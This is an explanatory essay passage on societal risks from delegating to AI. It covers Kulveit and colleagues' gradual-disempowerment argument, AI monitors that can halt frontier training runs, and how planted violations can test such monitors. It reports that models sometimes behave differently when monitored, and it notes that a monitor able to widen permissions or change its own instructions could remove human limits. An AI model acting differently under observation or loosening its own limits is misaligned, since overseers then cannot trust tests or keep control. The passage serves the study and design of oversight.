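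A fallback that works for one organisation may not work when every organisation relies on it. If one council automates its housing office, it can borrow caseworkers from its neighbours in an emergency. But if every council in the region automates and makes the same plan, none will have caseworkers to lend, even though each council's decision was reasonable on its own.

### Many small delegations

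In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better.
3. The less these institutions need people, the less power people have to make them respond.
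4. So humanity could lose much of its collective influence, perhaps permanently, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

The second premise is already true of many tasks, though laws can slow the process, as rules requiring a human to corroborate a dismissal do in a small way. The third premise is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have much influence because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work and taxes. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, which supports the premise, but Norway has remained a strong democracy with a large oil income. Institutions that were accountable before the money arrived may be able to stay that way.

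Another reply is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If everyone had a capable assistant that did what they wanted, they could notice the trend earlier and organise against it. This would help most with problems caused by ignorance and less with those caused by competition. A firm may understand that general automation weakens everybody's position and still automate to avoid losing to its rivals. Preventing this would take an agreement or a law that binds the rivals too, although AI might make one easier to negotiate.

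Nobody has observed a society go through the whole process, so the argument describes a possible danger, not a forecast. It still gives governments a reason to consider their delegations together. A ministry that approves automated benefits, tax assessments and housing allocation one at a time should also ask how many of these decisions it could return to people in the same year.

### Machines that check machines

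In November 2026 AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Errors those systems miss could carry over into later models, according to Inc. Russia. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

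The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model watches the training of every frontier model at OpenAI and can itself tell Control Room, the company's shutdown system, to stop a job. This could increase people's control, because they respond too slowly to catch every problem in time. A fuse similarly cuts the power before anyone smells smoke, but people still control it because they chose what it responds to and can test and replace it.

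An AI monitor is harder to test because it has to judge what another system is doing. Wiener warned that complete obedience and complete intelligence don't go together, and gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. Similarly, a monitor can end up making decisions for staff, even if it isn't designed to seek power, when they can't follow its reasoning but accept every verdict anyway.

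People can keep some control by planting violations for the monitor to find, as an office can do with its human reviewers. If they plant 300 and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of violations of that kind. But 凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, so the monitor may miss more real violations than this test suggests. Adding a second monitor helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

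Whether machine supervisors extend human control or replace it also depends on which decisions they make. A monitor that can only pause jobs may waste time and computing, but people can correct its mistakes by restarting the work. A monitor that can also restart jobs, widen an agent's permissions or change its own instructions could, through a single error, remove the limits people rely on. It is safer to let machines stop jobs quickly and require a named person who has seen the evidence to approve any restart. In the benefits office, a monitor could freeze the debt notices overnight, and the manager would decide in the morning whether to send any of them.
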